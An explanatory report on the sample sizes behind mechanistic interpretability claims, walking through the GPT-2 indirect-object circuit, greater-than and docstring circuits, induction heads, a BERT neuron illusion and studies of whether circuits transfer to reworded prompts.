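# How much input data interpretability claims need before they generalize

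## What does a mechanistic claim say, and about which inputs and models?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by describing its internal parts. Its results are mechanistic claims, which are statements that certain parts of a model produce a certain behaviour or represent a certain concept. Researchers arrive at such a claim by running the model on some inputs, recording or altering what happens inside, and generalizing. A claim's input population is the set of all inputs it covers, which is nearly always larger and more varied than the set anyone tested.

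This section uses one claim as its example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, identifies who receives something in a sentence. The model is tiny and long obsolete, but the explanation became the field's standard test case, and researchers were still examining it in 2026.

### The parts of a language model

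A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers that token to come next. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates these lists through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads (144 in all) and a block called an MLP. At each position in the text, an attention head gives weight to ("attends to") certain tokens up to that point and copies information from them into that position's list. An MLP transforms each position's list separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

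A model's weights stay the same after training, but its activations, the numbers its parts output, change with every input. Most interpretability methods work on activations, so their measurements come from running the model on some particular text.

Each part of the model produces output that later parts take as input, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the connections as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers claim carries out a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. Changing any of these produces a different task, even if the name stays the same.

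### The circuit for indirect object identification

The task in the GPT-2 study is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with slots for two names, a place and an object. They used each template in both name orders and filled the slots from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words.

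They measured success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because it compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scored the next token, reported 79.7% accuracy for the model.

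To find the heads responsible, the researchers used activation patching, which means running the model on two prompts, copying one part's activation from one run into the other, and seeing how the output changes. They paired each IOI prompt with a counterpart that used the same template but three different, unrelated names, so there was no correct answer. If copying in a head's output from the counterpart sharply reduces the logit difference, that head was carrying information needed for the task. They mostly used a narrower version called path patching, which passes the copied activation only along the direct route from a head to a chosen target and holds the other heads at their original values. Starting from the logits, they looked for the heads that feed the output directly, then for the heads that feed those, and so on. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

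| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to produce the repetition signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the subject, S) |
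| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when researchers disable the name movers |

In words, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

The researchers checked the circuit by ablation, which replaces a part's output with a neutral value. Zero is a poor choice, since later parts may depend on the usual level of the signal. They used the head's average output over the three-name prompts of the same template instead. This preserves what is constant in the template, such as its grammar, and erases what varies, such as which name came up twice. They ablated every head outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour survived. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) the average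 with only the circuit intact, then

faithfulness = F(C) ÷ F(M) = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%.

The MLPs stayed on throughout, so the figure concerns the 26 heads with every MLP still running.

Both terms of the ratio are averages over prompts, and this affects the score considerably. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Computing the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave a substantially higher score. Replacing the average activations with activations from individual three-name prompts gave a lower one. The 87% therefore depends on the templates, the ablation and the formula as well as the circuit.

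### Five kinds of claim

"These 26 heads perform IOI" is a claim that a circuit does a task. Interpretability papers make four other kinds of claim, and the IOI work includes something close to each.

A feature claim is a claim that a direction in the model's activations represents a concept. Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. They then label each feature by reading the text on which it is active. Calling an attention head a "name mover" also labels it, though Wang and colleagues supported that label with interventions.

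A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Someone could train one on GPT-2 small to report which name occurs twice in a prompt. If it worked, the activations would contain that information, but the model might not use it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes.

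A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour. In the IOI study's closest equivalent, the researchers replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

The last kind is a claim of absence, which says that the model contains no mechanism for a certain behaviour, or none besides the known one. Any claim to have found the whole circuit includes a claim of absence. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The gaps were small when they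 removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A gap that large indicates that the circuit is incomplete. A single counterexample refutes a claim of absence, so how hard researchers looked for one matters more than how many easy checks the claim passed. The most ambitious version, called "enumerative safety", would require an inventory of everything in the model.

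What these claims can rest on depends on what the researcher did to the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the case of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- If some activations correlate with refusal, then refusal is readable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes it.
- If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has an effect under the tested conditions. That does not make it *the* refusal mechanism, and it may fail on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).
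- If an edit would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, that holds for that prompt. Extending it to others takes a further model of how the parts interact.

By this standard, a circuit study like the one on IOI provides the middle kind of evidence. It shows that ablation changes behaviour on the prompts studied, but not whether the circuit is the only part of the model that could produce that behaviour.

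### Three samples behind every claim

The prompts are the most visible sample in a mechanistic study. A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs, which 15 templates in two orders turn into 297,000 different IOI prompts, even before varying the place or object. But these prompts follow only 30 sentence patterns, each with two people, one of whom is named twice. The original study also tested prompts outside these patterns by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names repeated. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that never occurs with the templates and that the study left out of its analysis. Even on the templates, the circuit agrees with nearly all of the model's right answers but, as Zhang and colleagues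 found, with only about 15% of its wrong ones.

A label rests on a sample of text, which may differ from the prompts being studied. Wang and colleagues checked their labels on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Two of the three duplicate token heads behaved as their name suggests, but the third, head 10 in the model's first layer, showed no sign of this. On ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token, and it attended to an earlier occurrence when the token was a repeated name. "Duplicate token head" is therefore a fair description of this head on IOI prompts but a poor one elsewhere. SAEs also depend on a sample of text, because their training text shapes the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where SAEs trained on general text lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. A researcher with only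 the general-text SAEs could have concluded that the model had no such feature.

The IOI study examined only one model in detail. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also found a small set of heads that affected the logits directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested something more complicated. The study defends its focus on one model by comparison with model organisms in biology, such as fruit flies and mice, which teach us about other species too. The comparison is reasonable as a research strategy, but it doesn't justify generalizing to other models in the same way, because biologists have a worked-out idea of how species are related. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and finds no clear principle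 for what a representative sample of such instances would be. Even "the same circuit" needs a definition, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and another training run could put the name movers anywhere in the layer.

One finding from these samples can be read in three ways. The first is an undisputed report of what happened on prompts from the 15 templates, where ablating every attention head outside the circuit, with the MLPs left running, preserved 87% of the average logit difference. The second, "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with these 26 heads," covers every sentence in which the model identifies an indirect object, including sentences unlike the templates. The third, "Language models identify indirect objects by discarding the repeated name," extends the claim to models that nobody examined. Papers easily shift between these readings, often within an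 abstract, but each broader reading needs additional evidence.

The difference matters most when someone wants to rely on the claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It concerns a particular system, so it often doesn't need claims about language models in general. It does need a claim that holds for whatever the system's users will type, and a finding about 15 templates covers far too few inputs to provide one.

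### Too small a sample, or the wrong one

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe generalizing from a set of prompts to the whole population in statistical terms. Each connection in the model has an importance score on each prompt, which is the change in output when a researcher patches that connection. The researcher wants to know each connection's average score over the whole population of prompts, but has only the average over a finite set. The circuit is built from the connections that score highest on that set.

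Such an average is noisy if the set is small. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean score. If the prompts are independent, the typical error of the average is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so more data reduces this kind of error predictably. A hundred prompts would give the mean to within about 5%, and 10,000 to within about 0.5%.

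Now suppose that the connection matters only half as much in sentences outside the templates. An estimate from template prompts will then be about twice the true value for those sentences, and increasing the number of prompts from a hundred to ten thousand will only reduce the margin of error from 5% to 0.5%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish these two problems in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They use "resampling variance" for the change in a circuit when new prompts come from the same distribution, and "rephrasing variance" for the change when the wording is different.

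Several different circuits may also fit the evidence equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. More prompts, or better-chosen ones, may not solve it. The IOI study has a mild case. A circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so faithfulness was no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit. Telling the two apart took a different experiment, the completeness test.

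The clearest demonstration that the wrong sample can lead to error is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model that Google published in 2018. The researchers looked for the meaning of single neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

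None of these samples was small, and another million Quora questions would presumably have turned up more songs. The collections occupy different regions of the model's activation space, so the most activating sentences in one may have nothing in common with those in another. A researcher can't detect this from a single collection. Methods such as the bootstrap estimate noise by redrawing the sample many times and recording how much the result changes, but every redraw of Quora questions still contains only Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' pilot experiments on one dataset had suggested clear and consistent meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried a different dataset.

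## How many prompts, tokens and models do published findings rest on?

A study usually uses different numbers of prompts for different steps. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should finish with a number above 32. To find the parts of the model responsible, they patched activations on only 490 prompts, "for computational reasons". They then tested the resulting circuit on 10,000 prompts. The full model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, and the circuit put 72.7 points more.

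Every one of those prompts was the same sentence with a different noun and start year. With 120 nouns and 768 start years, the template can produce 92,160 prompts, so the test covered roughly a tenth of them. That is an excellent sample of what the template can produce. As a sample of the ways people write about one number exceeding another, it is a sample of one. (Hanna and colleagues did also look for related tasks that activate the circuit, which is a separate test.)

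The four numbers to look for are the size of the discovery set, the size of the test set, the number of templates or text collections both sets come from, and the number of models examined. The discovery set is the inputs researchers use to find an explanation, and the test set is the separate inputs they use to check it.

### The numbers

The table below lists how many prompts, tokens and models selected studies used. The selection favours circuits and widely reused tasks, so it can't show how common small samples are in the field. Feature labels, probes and steering vectors depend on different kinds of samples, and the report covers them later.

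*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Causal tracing, also from 2022, is a method for finding where a model stores facts. Researchers add noise to the words that name the subject of a fact, then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

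The other rows concern methods more than particular circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) automates the search for circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. The resampling study in the last row is by Wu and colleagues.

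| Finding or study | Inputs used to find it | Inputs used to check it | Templates or text | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit, 2022 | More than 200 prompt pairs per patching experiment | Prompts from the same templates | 15, each in two name orders | 1 |
| Induction heads, 2022 | 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens, plus repeated random tokens | Head ablations, in small models only | Random excerpts from one dataset | 34 |
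| Causal tracing, 2022 | 1,000 factual prompts | No separate set for the traces | Hand-written templates for each type of fact | 5 |
| Greater-than circuit, 2023 | 490 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Docstring circuit, 2023 | Batches of 50 prompts | Batches of 50 prompts | 1 main format | 1 |
| Edge Pruning, 2024 | Up to 100,000 IOI prompts | Known circuits in two purpose-built models | IOI templates; logic puzzles in two formats | 2 |
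| Adversarial test, 2024 | None (it tested three published circuits) | 1 million pairs per task, from 2,000 prompts | Templates of the original tasks | 2 |
| MIB: IOI, 2025 | 10,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 43 | 4 |
| MIB: addition, 2025 | 34,400 prompts | 9,840 prompts | 6 | 1 |
| MIB: questions about colours, 2025 | 110 prompts | 100 prompts | 1 main format | 3 |
| MIB: school science questions, 2025 | 3,370 questions | 3,548 questions | Each question worded separately | 2 |
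| Resampling study, 2026 | Four samples of 1,000 prompts per task | The four samples, compared with one another | Each template analysed separately | 4 |

The table leaves out the prompts that MIB sets aside for tuning. MIB's entry in the last column counts the models in the benchmark's comparison of circuit methods. The largest model in the table has 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

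Nobody appears to have published a full census of how many prompts, tokens and models interpretability findings rest on. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an audit of 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. It assesses whether results are coherent, reproducible and general, but doesn't tally sample sizes. The audit does suggest that a census based on papers alone would miss some details. In one agent's attempt to replicate a published result, a key correlation came from only a subset of the examples. This came to light only after a second agent reran the work and got a different value.

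### Many prompts, few sentences

The number of prompts in a study is a poor measure of how varied they are. MIB's arithmetic data has about 75,000 prompts in six wordings. Its science data has about 7,800 questions, each worded differently because people wrote them for school tests. Which set is better depends on the claim. The arithmetic prompts that Mueller and colleagues generated use every possible pair of one- and two-digit numbers, so they include all the numbers relevant to a claim about adding such pairs. But they include only six of the many ways to ask for a sum, which is a small sample for a claim about how a model adds whenever someone asks it to.

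Combining prompts can make a sample look larger still. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts, made by crossing 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 altered ones. They note that these pairs aren't independent and suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. (Another section covers the arithmetic of such "effective" sample sizes.) They also borrowed a version of the IOI data in which the characters give each other only eight kinds of object, and the circuit might behave quite differently with other objects.

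The rows of the table aren't independent either. Five of the 12 rows use IOI prompts. Reusing these prompts lets researchers compare results, but it also means that much of what the field knows about circuits comes from variations on a sentence about Mary and John going to the shop. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because earlier studies had used them a lot and the other two because earlier studies had not. They warn that reusing the same tasks rewards methods that happen to suit those tasks.

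Their IOI data is also the best designed in the table. They divided the templates, names, places and objects into four separate groups and built each split from its own group. A method that finds a circuit on the training prompts is therefore tested on unfamiliar sentences. The final test set is hidden, so researchers must submit their results for scoring. In the greater-than study, by contrast, discovery and test prompts came from the same template.

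Counting tokens causes similar confusion. Olsson and colleagues recorded how well each model predicted every token in 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens, or about 5 million tokens in total. Tokens in the same excerpt share a topic and a style, so they carry less information than 5 million unrelated tokens would. For one analysis, which compared whole models by their pattern of errors, they took one random token from each excerpt. That left 10,000 data points, a count that better reflects the amount of independent evidence. The gap between the total number of tokens and the evidence for a particular claim can be far wider in work on features. An SAE may learn its dictionary from billions of tokens, while a person or model labels each feature after reading a few dozen excerpts.

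The number of models in a study can also mislead, because some measurements may cover only a few of them. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times, which makes theirs by far the broadest study in the table. But they ran ablations only on the small models, because ablation required the most computation. Their most ambitious claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They rate the evidence for this claim as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but as medium and correlational for large models.

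Olsson and colleagues had much less evidence for their suggestion that induction heads also match abstract patterns, beyond literal repetition. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), their evidence from a classification task was a qualitative look at the attention patterns in one example. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) covers 45 language tasks and models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models given a few worked examples lost more accuracy when a different group of heads, called function vector heads, was ablated than when induction heads were.

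A sample can contain many prompts and still be narrow because of how they were selected. The 1,000 prompts used for causal tracing all covered facts that GPT-2 XL already got right. For larger models, the researchers reused these prompts and dropped any that the new model answered differently. This is sensible for finding where a model stores facts, since there is no stored answer to find when the model gets a fact wrong. Mueller and colleagues likewise argue that a mechanistic analysis tells us little unless the model can do the task. But the resulting findings are about how models get things right, and a safety case will often need evidence about how they go wrong.

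### Why the samples are small

Exact patching is expensive, because every connection needs its own run of the model on every prompt. Scoring E connections on N prompts therefore takes about

N × E runs of the model.

Code Llama-13B, the larger model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, has 3.88 million connections at their level of detail. Removing each one separately on 200 prompts would take 776 million runs. ACDC, an early automated method, removes connections one at a time, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that it can't handle more than a few hundred examples. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week. Exact patching of connections produced a score for only three of their 11 combinations of task and model, all on the two smallest models.

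There are now good shortcuts. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once. It takes the difference between a part's activations on the ordinary and the altered prompt, and multiplies it by the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

estimated effect = (ordinary activation − altered activation) × slope.

Wu and colleagues note that this needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. For 200 prompts, that makes 600 passes instead of 776 million. The estimates can be poor because the formula assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations, which it doesn't. A refinement averages the slope over several points between them. Edge Pruning instead gives each connection an adjustable strength, trains all the strengths together to turn off as many connections as possible without changing the model's answers, and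 then rounds each one to on or off. This remains efficient with 100,000 examples.

Limited compute is therefore no longer a good reason to use only a few hundred prompts when searching for a circuit in a small model. It is still a fair reason not to confirm every connection by exact patching, particularly in large models.

The need for matched pairs is harder to avoid. Patching is informative only if the two prompts differ just in the feature being studied, and they usually need to line up token by token too. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that GPT-2 reads as single tokens. Hanna and colleagues had to exclude years such as 1700, which GPT-2 reads as one token rather than the usual two. Even a careful swap can change more than intended. The researchers who found the docstring circuit once replaced the word "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent, and only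 later realized that the model treats "param" specially.

Templates make it easy to produce matched pairs of prompts, because researchers can change one slot and leave the rest of the sentence alone. For each IOI prompt, Mueller and colleagues could generate eight altered versions, which isolate different pieces of information such as the order of the names or which name appears twice. For the science questions, they could only reorder or relabel the answers, because every question is different and they had no systematic way to alter the content. Patching experiments can therefore isolate less as the text becomes more natural. Until someone finds a way to produce matched pairs from ordinary text in bulk, circuit studies will probably keep relying on templates.

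The choice of model limits which tasks researchers can study. On the MIB benchmark, GPT-2 small answers 92% of IOI prompts correctly, but only 6% of the questions about colours and 3% of the science questions. A researcher who wants a model small enough to analyse in detail therefore has few behaviours to choose from, and those tend to be simple.

People also need time to interpret what they find. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in Code Llama-13B that use about 0.04% of its connections, or roughly 1,500. They worked out what one pair of attention heads seems to do and left most of the rest unexplained. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on their duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Checking other people's work is also slow. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, with only one expert looking at each. Interpreting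 a hundred times more circuits would take a research team years, far longer than the extra hours a computer would need to run a hundred times more prompts.

### When one prompt is enough

Some methods are designed to explain a single prompt. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others to produce one particular output. Counted as in the table, this is a sample of one, which is fine in some cases.

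The simplest question is about a single output. Suppose a model has given a user dangerous advice and the developer wants to know why. The input population is then just the user's prompt, so there are no other prompts to sample. The explanation can still be wrong if the replacement features represent the model badly or the comparison is poor. Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered prompt partly defines the task. If researchers swap a name in an IOI prompt for a random one, they are asking why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not why it produced the right name at all. Researchers who explain one output should therefore state what the alternative was.

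A single prompt can also refute a general claim. In causal tracing averaged over 1,000 facts, the activations at the last token of the subject's name were decisive, particularly in the model's early and middle layers. But when GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the activations at "Mitsubishi" mattered, while those at the last token, "Electric", hardly did. Estimating how often such exceptions occur requires a proper sample.

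Analyzing prompts one at a time can also be useful. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over all the prompts first, as most studies do, would have blended the two groups and hidden the difference. When a model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, it makes more sense to explain each prompt separately before deciding whether to average.

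A single prompt can't support a claim about a task. Wu and colleagues recount that early circuit studies often looked at single prompts, and that researchers moved to averages because single cases revealed little about how a model handles a task as a whole. Attribution graphs have the same problem, which can also be addressed by running the method on many prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with the greater-than task. The prompts in its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* follow Hanna and colleagues' template, except that every event must begin in the 1700s.

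## Which circuits failed when tested on other prompts, and which held?

A circuit should behave like the full model on its task, so a natural check is to run both on many prompts and look for the ones where they differ most. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this with the published circuits for IOI, docstring completion and greater-than. They compared the probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

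divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p is the full model's probability for a token, q is the circuit's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Identical outputs give zero. If the model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.6 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5 would mean less than 1%.

To run each circuit alone, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced the signals from outside it with signals from a second, altered prompt. In the original data, the two prompts were closely matched. For example, an IOI prompt about a kiss at a restaurant would be paired with one about other people but the same kiss and restaurant. For their main test, they paired every ordinary prompt with every altered one, and they also ran a version with matched pairs.

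| Circuit | Average, mixed pairs | Worst, mixed pairs | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With mixed pairs, the IOI and docstring circuits failed badly on ordinary prompts. The IOI circuit did worst on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top choice was "them", and its top three didn't include "Tiffany". "Them" would be a sensible ending for the altered prompt, in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one altered prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the real prompt had no such parameter. In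 both tasks, parts of the model outside the circuit carried information that changed the answer.

The average of 5.15 for mixed pairs makes the IOI circuit look worse than it is in normal use. With matched pairs, the average was 0.59, and only one pair in a hundred exceeded 2.49. In defense of the mixed pairs, the researchers point out that the published explanation gives the place and object no role, so changing them shouldn't matter. The mixed pairs are therefore a fair test of the written explanation, even though they are harsh on the circuit itself.

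The circuit failed badly even on some matched pairs. In each of the ten worst IOI examples that the paper lists, the full model named the recipient, but the circuit named the giver, which it should suppress. All ten came from one template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere. The researchers suspected that some parts of the model become active only when a romantic object appears, such as a kiss or a necklace. The evidence for this is weak, since the data had only eight objects and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involved a basketball. But the circuit's fit to the model did vary with the object, which the explanation of the circuit doesn't predict.

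The greater-than circuit did much better. On its worst matched pair, it did about as well as the IOI circuit did on an average one. On mixed pairs, it did worst when the start year was late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers. Even in the ten worst mixed cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. However, all of these prompts followed the same greater-than template.

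### A circuit that did better than its model

According to the published account, the IOI circuit discards the name that occurs twice and outputs the other, so it should have no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit on them in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts add a short sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. Their TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. Each set has 200 prompts, and the right answer is always Mary.

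| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

The circuit kept working where its algorithm should have failed, but it didn't match the model well. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the model, so the ideal score is 1, and a score of 2.586 is as far off, as a ratio, as a score of 0.39. The extra mentions greatly lowered GPT-2's confidence in Mary but had little effect on the circuit. Anyone who studied only the circuit would wrongly conclude that repeating the recipient's name hardly affects GPT-2.

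The cause was the way researchers run a circuit alone. The IOI circuit is a list of heads at particular positions in the prompt, and it includes its duplicate token heads only at the second mention of the giver, John. Everywhere else, the test replaces their output with an average. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model receives competing signals that John has appeared before and that Mary has. The circuit receives only the signal about John, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary. Its definition already specifies which name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. The effect is clear in one S-inhibition head, which attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model but more than twice as much to John as to Mary in the circuit.

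They then searched for new circuits for the two kinds of prompt. Both reused all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. DoubleIO needed ten more connections, which carry the signal about Mary's second mention, and TripleIO needed 20. The new circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.78. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads, but the algorithm doesn't generalize. When both names repeat, GPT-2 needs some way to choose between them, and it seems to rely partly on word order. One of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the recipient's. "Discard the repeated name" leaves this out, and testing more standard IOI prompts wouldn't have exposed the omission, because only one name repeats in them.

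### Strict tests on the original prompts

A circuit can also fall short on the prompts that researchers used to find it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits through three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after researchers disable the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
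- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

Two of the six circuits came from small artificial models compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Both passed, which suggests that the tests are sensible. The induction circuit, found in a two-layer model, passed independence and minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the tests. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. It passes minimality in the main text, but in the appendix fewer than half of its connections stood out from random ones.

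The sizes of the failures are more informative than the verdicts. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, docstring on 10%, greater-than on 7% and induction on 3%, where a perfect match would give 50%. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and a fifth of the IOI circuit's without much effect on faithfulness. Still, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

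The greater-than circuit did well on divergence but failed the equivalence test, which counts how often the circuit scores lower than the full model and ignores by how much. A small but consistent shortfall is therefore enough to fail. Hanna and colleagues had already reported such a shortfall, of nine percentage points. That is close enough to explain roughly how GPT-2 picks a year, but not to replace the model with its circuit.

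A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier and a pass weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real violation. The data for induction, which performed best among the circuits found in trained models, consisted of 40 passages of 300 tokens.

### Rewording the task

These early tests covered a handful of circuits in very small models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested rewording on a larger scale, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence) and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The variants kept the task the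 same but changed the grammar, the difficulty or the kind of words. For example, one IOI variant has three people, and another uses letters in place of names.

For each variant of the task, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then ran the circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant and compared its score with that of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a failure only if the first circuit's score was lower by more than the noise they estimated by bootstrap.

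| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion circuits held best, transferring in both directions in all three models. IOI circuits were among the worst. The overall figure of 43 out of 136 is a poor estimate of how often circuits transfer in general, because three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding.

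Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but a circuit for two numbers didn't cover three. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are stronger evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives similar evidence for IOI. Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because the number of possible wordings is unlimited.

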